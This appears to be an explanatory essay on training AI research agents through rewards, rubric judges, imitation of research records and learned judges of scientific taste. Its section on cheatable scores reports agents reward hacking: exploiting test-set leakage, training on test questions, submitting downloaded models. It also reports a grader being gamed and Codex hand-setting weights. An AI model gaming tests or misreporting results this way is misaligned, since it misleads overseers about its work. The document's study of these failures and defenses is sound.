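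They first had another agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, work through the nine tasks and record what it did. To keep the recordings varied, they gave it different ideas to try each time, drawn from lists about data, model design and training methods. They then trained Qwen to imitate the 10,000 recordings.

For the reinforcement learning, they took 10,000 situations from the middle of those recordings. In each one, Qwen chose a single action, such as an edit to the code, and the system carried it out. An invalid action or a program error earned −1. A valid action that didn't edit the code earned 0, as did an edit that failed for reasons such as running out of memory. A successful edit earned

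reward = (new score − old score) ÷ (best human score − starting score).

Suppose the starting program has an accuracy of 50%, the best human program has 90%, and an edit raises accuracy from 60% to 66%. The reward is the edit's 6-point gain divided by the 40-point human improvement, or 0.15. This division puts tasks with different metrics on the same scale.

On ten tasks it had not trained on, the finished agent improved on the starting program by an average of 15.9%. With imitation alone, the average improvement was close to zero. It rose to about 3%, 6% and 16% when Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks. But two of the ten test tasks accounted for almost four fifths of the total gain, and the average improvement on the other eight was only about 4%.

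An agent also can't learn to plan from rewards for single steps. Reading the data carefully earns 0 even if it leads to a much better edit three steps later, and an edit that temporarily lowers the score earns a penalty even if it makes a larger gain possible. Liu and colleagues also tried training on whole rollouts, which can in principle reward such steps, but this was slower and improved on the starting program by only 2.9% on the unseen tasks.

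### Running ideas to score them

Si and colleagues trained a model only to propose ideas and built an automated executor to do the engineering. The model writes an idea in plain English. A coding model then drafts ten versions of the code change in parallel and corrects any that don't fit the existing program, with at most two corrections each. The executor takes the first version that fits, runs the experiment on whatever chips are free and returns the score.

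They used this system on two problems. One was training the small language model described earlier, where the reward was 1 divided by the validation loss after 25 minutes. The other was improving a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, where the reward was the trained model's accuracy.

Si and colleagues then compared two ways of learning from the scores. The first, evolutionary search, does not change the model's parameters. In each round, they prompted the model for variants that combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline. They also prompted it for ideas unlike those already tried. The share of variants started at half and grew over time.

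Within ten rounds, search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem had reached 68.8%. The 69.4% was the highest of about 500 results on one validation set, so it is probably due partly to luck. On the other problem, search with Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time needed to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

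The researchers trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, using the same basic algorithm as DeepSeek. Each step on the language-model problem tested 128 ideas at once, on 1,024 chips. The average reward rose on both problems, going from 25.3% to 34.3% in 40 rounds on the mathematics problem. But the best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The average was still well below the unmodified program's 48.0%, because ideas that failed to run scored zero. The model could therefore raise its average most easily by no longer proposing ideas that might crash. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model learned to reason less. On the language-model problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 in the last were versions of two simple changes, swapping one standard normalization layer for another or averaging several saved copies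 of the model.

In research, one excellent result is usually worth more than many mediocre ones, but training on the average score can discourage the ambitious ideas that produce it. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, while an ambitious one scores 70% one time in five and otherwise crashes and scores zero. The ambitious idea averages 14%, so training favors the safe one. But a researcher who ran five such ambitious ideas and kept the best result would have a 67% chance of getting a 70%.

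This comparison does not show that search beats reinforcement learning in general, because the search used much stronger models and the reinforcement learning used a single prompt for each problem, which did little to keep the model versatile. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but stopped when they saw no clear early gains.

### Rubrics as rewards

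A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually another AI model, checks one by one. Rubrics make it possible to score work that has no single correct answer. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Faraday, an agent that replicates figures from papers.

Replica is a collection of 310 tasks, each based on a figure from one of 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, the agent gets the paper with one figure of results blacked out, and has an hour and a seventh of a chip to redo the experiment behind it. This is often too little for the original experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

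Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The criteria cover how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent was honest. The judge is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.

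Faraday itself is Qwen3.6-27B, which plans the work and delegates coding to Codex. Falck and colleagues trained it with a modified version of DeepSeek's algorithm. They averaged three judgements of each rollout to reduce noise, and they also had the judge do some of the credit assignment. The judge gives each of the agent's turns a weight, and training multiplies the advantage of every token in that turn by it. The weights satisfy

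sum of (uₖ × nₖ) = sum of nₖ,

where uₖ is the weight of turn k and nₖ is its number of tokens. The average weight per token is therefore 1, so the weights move credit between turns without changing the total. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps.

Before training, Qwen with the same tools was the weakest agent they tested. Afterwards, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 on the test tasks and 8% higher than Codex on its own. Rewriting Codex's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback barely narrowed the gap. In one training task, replicating a 2002 result on LSTMs, the network at first failed to learn. Codex began setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

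The 6% and 8% are the judge's scores, and Faraday was trained to raise those scores. Falck and colleagues therefore paid experts with completed or ongoing PhDs to rank rollouts. On tasks chosen because the rubric judge and a simpler AI judge disagreed, the rubric judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the experts', which is equivalent to agreeing on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between experts was also low, at 0.30, or agreement on about 65% of pairs.

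In another check, the experts looked at 41 Faraday rollouts that the judge had rated far ahead of both Claude's and Codex's. They preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 cases. The experts therefore usually agreed with the judge's strong preferences, but this doesn't establish that they would prefer Faraday on a typical task.

Rubrics can also score the design of a study before anyone runs it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans and used an unchanged copy of the same model to grade them, which it could do because only the grader was given the rubric. The reward was the share of the ten items that the plan satisfied, minus 1 if the plan broke format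 rules such as a 750-word limit.

Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. They judged these plans sounder and more likely to succeed, but slightly less clear and needlessly complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, however, and Si and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, AI-generated research ideas often looked convincing but failed when people implemented them.

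### When the score can be cheated

Goel and colleagues' grader became less reliable as training went on. After about step 120, its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model that took no part in training. The plans had started to include superfluous details, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The word limit also helped guard against inflated scores, since longer plans tend to satisfy more items and AI judges tend to favour length anyway.

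Experiments with numerical scores have loopholes as well, and some of them are in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, generated datasets in which many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. The number to predict was

target = part predictable from the features + offset for that source + noise.

Because the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test set, an agent could greatly reduce its error on the public test by averaging each source's training rows to estimate that source's offset. This did not help on a hidden test set with new sources. AI judges classified 82.5% of attempts at this task as reward hacking, and 57.1% of attempts across all three tasks in the benchmark.

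Half of the instructions asked only for a good public score, so an agent might reasonably have thought the trick was allowed. The other half warned against such shortcuts, but the warning lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Training an agent on the public score would make this worse by rewarding the shortcut whenever it worked. Training on the hidden score would remove the incentive if the hidden data came from new sources.

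Rank and colleagues found more blatant cheating. Some of their agents trained on the test questions, and others submitted a finished model that they had downloaded. An AI judge looks for such cheating and gives a cheating agent the untrained model's score. This rule is sensible for a benchmark but may be too lenient for training. Suppose honest work scores 30, the untrained model scores 2, and cheating scores 80 if the judge misses it. If the judge catches half of the cheats, cheating scores 41 on average, and it beats honest work until the judge catches about 64%. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it would also punish honest agents whenever the judge wrongly flagged them.

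Si and colleagues put the evaluation code for their mathematics problem in a separate file that the executor could not open or change. Falck and colleagues included honesty in their rubric, which they hid from Faraday. They argue that judging a whole rollout afterwards leaves less to exploit than a fixed formula. This may be true of crude tricks, since the judge can read the code. But a judge also has fixed weaknesses, and Goel and colleagues' model seems to have found some in little more than a hundred steps.

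### Whether the skill carries over to unscored research

There is decent evidence that practice on some research tasks helps with others. ML-Agent improved on tasks it had never seen, and it improved more when it had trained on a wider range of tasks. Faraday trained on machine learning papers and improved on papers from other sciences. After Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical papers, its plans for machine learning research improved by 15%, according to a panel of AI judges. The training probably taught it general planning habits, such as stating details and checking for overlooked flaws.

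Falck and colleagues also tried tasks closer to original research. They had Claude invent 20 variations on published experiments, each with either a new dataset or a new claim to test. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19. On eight full-scale replications that allowed up to eight hours and eight chips, Faraday beat Claude on five. However, no human had checked the judge's reliability on either kind of task, and Faraday still did not choose the questions itself.

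Part of experimental taste may be scorable, because a researcher with good taste can often guess which experiments will work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can make such guesses, using 2,653 real experiments. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes to one small language model's training, with or without records of experiments on four other models. The records raised the correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one from 0.63 to 0.73, averaged over five models. When it had to pick three experiments out of 16, the records also cut the improvement it lost by missing the best one by about half.

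In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help, because similar changes had helped other models. But this model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly from the description alone. Claude read the records but was not trained on them. Wang and colleagues hope to train models on such data. An agent could then get a score for its judgement about a proposed experiment without waiting for a new run.

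Experience can also hold an agent back. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes five agents that kept their code and notes as they moved between related research tasks. On average they found good solutions sooner, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved substantially better final results. Some agents lost their early advantage because they held on to old assumptions or chose badly among their final candidates.

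All of these tests still end in some kind of score. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training with a verifier improves work that a verifier can't grade, though in conversation rather than research. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with checkable answers and another on open-ended requests, using rewards from a model trained on human preferences for the open-ended requests.

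| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics gave 45% of the improvement that training with the reward model gave on one conversation benchmark, and 71% on the other. More verifiable practice didn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects did about as well in conversation as the one trained on mathematics. The type of task mattered as much as the type of reward, since using the reward model on the same mathematics problems raised the score on the first benchmark only to 34.3%.

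If research works the same way, agents trained on scored tasks will get noticeably better at open questions but will remain well behind agents that practise on open questions with a decent judge. That assumption is quite uncertain. AI models graded the conversations, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences, which would exaggerate its advantage. A pleasing answer to a chat request is also much easier to recognize than a good research programme.

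The failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw in open-ended research are what one would expect if skills learned on scored tasks carry over only partly. Their agents had no trouble with the engineering, but when AI reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. An agent has little reason to learn to change a study's design if it practices on tasks where someone else has fixed the question and the metric. But Kirgis and colleagues did not compare training methods, so their results don't show whether more scored practice would have helped.

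A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could give the central question of an unpublished paper to Qwen with Faraday's tools, before and after its training on Replica, and have the paper's authors grade the results without knowing which was which. An improvement would be good evidence that practice on scored tasks teaches some of the judgement that open research needs. Detecting a modest improvement would take many papers, and Kirgis and colleagues could manage only two because each required days of an expert's time.

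## The missing records of how research is done

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy recorded expert behaviour, so it doesn't need a score. With good records of how researchers choose problems, design experiments and decide when to give up, an agent could learn to do the same. Research papers are plentiful, but they leave out most of these decisions.

A useful record would include the situation a researcher faced, the options she considered, her choice and her reason for it. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example of sorted documents ran another check because the gap between the two losses was small enough to be due to chance. A model trained only on her choice might learn to run another check every time, while her reason would help it learn when another check is worthwhile.

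Training then makes the recorded choices more probable. The loss for a project with T decisions is

loss = −(sum, for t from 1 to T, of log π(aₜ | hₜ)),

where aₜ is the researcher's decision, hₜ is what had happened before it, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gives to that decision. If this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss for that decision falls from 1.61 to 0.69, whether or not the decision was a good one. Imitation can therefore cover choices that nobody knows how to grade. By contrast, *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which lists 24 types of research decision, only counts those with a defensible right answer.

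### What a finished account leaves out

A paper usually presents the path that worked and leaves out the failed attempts. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of machine learning research tasks to estimate how much work this can hide. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Papers also omit details of the work that succeeded. Of the 8,921 requirements experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine learning papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%.

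Marin, a project that trains language models in public, shows what a fuller record looks like. The model card for its 32-billion-parameter model states that the finished version uses QK-Norm, which keeps some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large. The card also names the training runs, including some that failed, but doesn't explain why the project changed its approach.

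Marin's retrospective explains that the team started without QK-Norm because a smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had both been stable without it. This time the loss kept jumping. According to Marin's report on the problem, when the team published the loss graph, some people replied that the run was doomed and others that it was probably fine.

At about step 56,400 the team limited the size of the gradients more tightly. That didn't work, so at about step 72,200 they also limited the size of each update, and they tried skipping suspicious updates. By step 80,000 the jumps had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon optimizer failed too, though the team thought it might have needed more tuning. Finally they added QK-Norm and continued training from the existing parameters. The loss recovered within about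 10 billion tokens and the jumps stopped.

An agent could learn from the model card that QK-Norm is a good idea, and it could learn something from the retrospective about when to stop patching a run and change the design.

The retrospective also explains why one version of the model did badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its training data had accidentally included the test questions in a different format, which seems to have made the test's usual format more confusing to the model. After the team replaced the mathematics data and fixed a separate problem with the order of the examples, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The model card gives both scores but not this explanation.

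But the team wrote the retrospective after they knew what had worked, so it may make the work look tidier than it was. Their public discussion threads and run logs are a closer record of what they knew at the time.

### Where the records are

Few projects publish this much, but most leave some traces.

| Source | What it captures | How much exists | Who holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
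| Code histories | Saved changes to the code, with dates | Many are public, but few show the research developing | Researchers and code-hosting sites | Licences and private repositories |
| Experiment trackers | Settings and results of each run, including failures | A lot, mostly private | Companies, universities and tracking services | Trade secrets |
| Lab notebooks | Plans, observations and sometimes reasons | Unknown | Research groups | Confidential, unpublished ideas |
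| Chat logs | Requests to AI assistants, and corrections | A lot, and growing | Employers and AI companies | Privacy and customer contracts |
| Review threads | Objections to nearly finished work, and replies | Many are public | Conferences, software projects and companies | Confidentiality of private reviews |
| Recorded screens | Clicks, keystrokes and images, but not thoughts | Little is public | Employers | Consent, passwords and private messages |
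| Paid demonstrations | Whatever the buyer requests, including reasons | As much as buyers will pay for | AI companies and data suppliers | Former employers' property rights |

Code histories are the easiest of these to study. Gong, Gu and colleagues (*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, 2026) started with about 15,000 papers from four years of NeurIPS. They kept only those whose public code was developed over at least 30 days before publication, and used a language model to group the code changes into research decisions. Only 599 papers, or about 4%, produced a usable history. These histories contain 13,271 decisions, about 24% of which the original researchers later abandoned or replaced.

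To test whether the histories are useful, Gong and colleagues showed a small Gemini model the first one, two or three decisions in other projects and had it predict the next. An AI judge gave each prediction up to four points for how closely it resembled what the researchers did next.

| Help given to the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Advice drawn from finished papers | 1.33 |
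| Advice drawn from histories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Advice drawn from histories in the real order | 1.62 |

The gain is modest, but it is good evidence that the order of decisions contains information that finished papers lack. It doesn't show that the predicted decisions were better, since the score only measures resemblance. Code also doesn't record options that a researcher considered but never tried.

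A larger collection comes from Kaggle, where contestants often publish successive versions of their programs. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,465 histories of human work from 134 contests, with a score for each version. It redistributes code only where the licence allows, and it omits work that contestants did outside Kaggle. Contestants also don't choose the problem or the metric.

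Lab notebooks may contain more of the reasoning, but *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out that outsiders almost never see them. Chat logs could partly replace these notebooks. Liu, Pei and colleagues argue that when a researcher works with a coding agent from first idea to final draft, their conversation already contains the design choices and dead ends as text. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers also think alone and talk to colleagues.

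Recording people at work has proved unpopular. In April 2026, Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reported that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the software, partly because it could capture passwords and immigration documents. Meta paused the programme in June after the data turned out to be visible across the company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026). Meta wanted the recordings to teach models basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus, rather than research judgement.

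OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors for real files from past and current jobs, along with the original request for each piece of work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The files could include code repositories. Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* reports that legal experts see a significant risk to intellectual property, because contractors have to judge for themselves what is confidential. These records still leave out the decisions made between the request and the finished file. A company could pay researchers to explain those decisions as they worked, but good researchers are expensive and a project can take months.

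### Two limits of copying

Even excellent records wouldn't make an agent trained to copy experts reliable over a long project. Suppose the agent makes a wrong decision 1% of the time in situations like the recorded ones. If it recovered from every mistake, it would average one wrong decision in a 100-decision project. But a mistake may lead to a situation that no recorded expert got into, where the agent has no example to follow. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. The agent then averages about 0.5 wrong decisions in a 10-decision project and 37 in a 100-decision project, which is about 70 times as many in a project ten times as long.

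The worst case is too pessimistic for language models, which have also learned a great deal from data other than the recordings. It is still a good reason to want records of failure, since they show how experts recover when something goes wrong. Another remedy is to let the agent work and ask experts what they would do in the situations it reaches, but this takes a lot of the experts' time.

The other limit is that a model that copies experts perfectly also copies their mistakes. Copying many experts can help if they make different mistakes. If three researchers each independently choose correctly 60% of the time, the majority choice is right about 65% of the time. But a majority vote won't correct mistakes that most of them share. A model that had copied the leading AI researchers of the 1970s, for example, would probably have dismissed backpropagation.

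A reward can take an agent past this limit if it measures whether the agent's own choices work. Gong and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to copy the recorded decisions. The model assigned steadily higher probabilities to those decisions, but the ones it wrote itself stopped improving after three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning then raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51. Because the reward measured resemblance to the human decision, this training made the model a better imitator but gave it no way to surpass the people it copied.

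### Agents' own logs

AI companies may not need to record many humans, because their agents now run experiments themselves and can log every command and result with almost no extra effort. Public collections of such logs are already large. *Scientist World* (2026) describes about 6,400 hours of work by research agents, which averaged 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the main idea per attempt. *Camyla* (2026) provides 232,499 logged events from research on medical images, including 40 successful experiments and 22 unsuccessful ones. The companies' private logs are presumably much larger. Agents can also write up dead ends that people rarely have time to document, as *Symposium* (2026) proposes.

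Training an agent to copy all of these logs would reproduce the current agents' habits, so a developer needs to know which decisions were good. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge decisions by what happened later. They look for decision forks, which are points where an agent could go in two directions and one led to a better outcome. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that were equivalent up to that point. For example, one attempt might then collect more data while the other changes the model, and only one succeeds. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took one direction, failed, and then finished the task another way.

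Pan and colleagues searched 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 at AI research tasks for forks, and a language model proposed 4,657. The researchers dropped a fork if every AI judge on a panel could answer it from the wording of the options alone, or if any judge was not convinced by the full record that the label was right. That left 502 questions, 112 of them about research. Two people reviewed 100 questions after seeing the outcomes. They had no clear preference in 28 of their 200 judgements and agreed with the label in 170 of the other 172.

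A model being tested sees the task, the work so far and the two options, but nothing that happened afterwards. It is shown the options in both orders and has to choose correctly each time, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% when the evidence came from substantial later work. Pan and colleagues tested two models at several reasoning settings, and more reasoning didn't help either one.

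They then used the software questions for training. They gave one copy of Qwen3.6-27B the better option and had it write reasoning that led to it, then trained a second copy to reproduce this reasoning without the answer. The second copy's score on questions from new tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. On 41 software tasks, its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%, close to the 39.0% achieved with perfectly correct advice.

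This is an impressive result for so little data, but it somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Pan and colleagues had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the agent also learned from the advice which decisions mattered and what the options were. Working those out is a large part of research taste. They also didn't compare against advice from the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training.

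### Whether they can replace expert records

For tasks with a clear outcome, agents' logs may well be better than human ones. A company can restart an agent many times from the same decision point and see which direction usually works, whereas a human project happens only once. But someone still has to judge the outcome. If two agents choose different research problems, comparing their logs won't show which problem was more worthwhile.

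Agents' logs also contain only the options that agents think of. Yan and colleagues compared human contestants with two agent systems on seven Kaggle contests. The best humans returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where they could have, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the earlier version had. One agent system returned to an earlier approach once across all its runs, and the other never did. Training an agent on the best decisions from such logs would teach it almost nothing about when to return to abandoned work. Both systems used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so stronger agents may be better at this.

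Detailed logs can also omit the reasons for decisions. In interviews reported by *Atlas* (2026), researchers struggled to reconstruct what their agents had decided and why, because the agents made important choices without pointing them out. Liu, Pei and colleagues found that giving agents records of earlier failed attempts helped them progress faster, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything very different.

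The most useful logs may be those of experts supervising agents. Each time a researcher rejects or revises an agent's plan, the log records an expert judgement about a situation that an agent actually got into, which the remedy for compounding errors requires. AI companies' own researchers probably produce many of these corrections already, but the supply could shrink as agents improve. When the agent set out its options and reasons, one researcher quoted in *Atlas* followed its top recommendation 80% of the time, and a log of someone accepting a suggestion doesn't show whether they thought about it.

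## Learning to judge research from citations, reviews and past results

Researchers have already judged millions of finished works by citing them, publishing them or testing them against each other. A developer who can't score a new idea can train a model on these judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The developer trains it on pairs of works to pick the one that did better, then uses it to compare ideas that nobody has tried.

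In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers has more citations. The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, and writes out its reasoning before choosing. One pair consists of two machine learning papers from late July 2025. One introduces GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other introduces Self-Foveate, a way of generating training instructions from ordinary text. The model reasoned that an optimization algorithm would stay useful for longer than a data pipeline, and it correctly chose GSPO.

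In training, the judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right paper and 0 for choosing the wrong one, and DeepSeek's algorithm turns these rewards into advantages. The rewards are verifiable because anyone can look up the citation counts.

An idea that isn't yet a paper has no citations, so the trained judge has to stand in for the verifier. Another model, the idea generator, reads a paper and proposes several follow-ups, and the judge compares each with all the others. An idea's reward is

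reward = comparisons won ÷ (number of ideas − 1).

Four ideas that win three, two, one and no comparisons get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The average reward is 0.5 whether the ideas are good or bad, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the generator is improving.

### Citations

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs from papers published through 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, and the preferred paper has at least eight more citations. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs and computer science for only about a tenth.

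On 1,000 test pairs with larger gaps, training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training papers, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without special training, and on the computer science pairs it scored 87.5%, compared with the trained judge's 83.5%. GPT-5.4 may have memorized which older papers became famous, but strong general models may also already have much of the ability this training develops.

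In *TastyBench*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all bad at predicting how quickly 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models would gather citations. Those papers covered similar topics and had at least 20 citations each, whereas the papers in each of Tong and colleagues' main test pairs differed by at least 32 citations. Distinguishing successful papers from unsuccessful ones is easier than ranking the successful ones. The models in *TastyBench* also saw only a summary of each idea, without results. Abstracts usually mention results, so a judge trained on abstracts may rely on evidence that isn't available for a new idea.

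Papers also get more citations when their topics are fashionable, or when their authors are famous or have access to computing power. Tong and colleagues tested for some of this by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so fame and broad topic can't explain everything it learned.

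The evidence that the judge leads to better ideas is weaker. A panel of three AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues took the rewards from a judge with no citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on training the judge on citations. Nobody ran experiments to test whether the ideas worked. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a learned impact reward, also based on evaluators' opinions of the ideas.

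Later citations could settle some of these questions, but only for published ideas and only after years. A judge trained on early citation counts would also learn to undervalue papers that researchers recognize late.

### Publication decisions and how far reviewers agree

Journals and conferences decide whether to publish a paper long before its citations accumulate. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal prestige an idea had been published in. They reduced each article to a pitch containing the research question and theory but no methods or results. After training on about 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field, the best models scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

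In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on 4,479 labelled pitches, and the editors had no such practice.

The model may also have learned which topics and styles belong to which journals. Gong and colleagues think surface cues are an unlikely explanation, because untrained models scored close to chance. But an untrained model wouldn't know which cues go with which tier either. When the researchers shortened the pitches, one small model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though a larger one fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Standards also drift over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same model trained on newer data scored 58.3%. Nobody knows yet whether the method works as well in machine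 learning, where conferences matter more than journals.

Conference decisions are quite noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) report the results.

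| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. Reviewers' inexperience can't fully explain the disagreement, since about a third of the time even co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

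Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up citations for the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). This is partly expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

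A judge trained on such decisions could therefore be useful for filtering out weak ideas but poor at identifying excellent ones. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which pushes towards whatever scores highest. Training on thousands of examples can average out one reviewer's quirks, so the judge may be more consistent than any reviewer, but it can't remove a preference that most reviewers share, such as the bias towards incremental work that Gong and colleagues acknowledge.

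### Expert preferences

Experts can also judge proposals before anyone has done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in.

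The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, but a model could score higher. If the labelers and the other researchers are equally reliable and their mistakes are unrelated, each group is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels.

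Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to.

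Baig and colleagues tested existing models and did not train a judge. When they showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often applied crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A judge trained on the preferences of a handful of experts might well learn similar rules.

The recorded discussions suggest how much of this signal could be checked against later events. Different expectations about what would work, or how future AI would behave, caused 23% of the disagreements, and experiments could settle some of those. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment can settle, and 17% came from misreading the proposal.

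### Results that researchers already have

Published experiments provide a more objective signal. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods compared in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and labelled the method that won on more of the benchmarks as better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 newer ones, with a search tool that could find only older papers. With the search tool, the model identified the better method about 52% of the time before training and 77% after.

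On 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The gap is only seven pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer, but their score is some evidence that people also find it hard to guess results from a description.

Papers mostly report successes, so a judge could do well by learning to tell a paper's own method from the older methods it beats. Wen and colleagues found little sign of this. Accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding famous laboratories' names to the losing method lowered accuracy only slightly. They also tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

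The harder test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, each of which had taken a researcher about 100 hours. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

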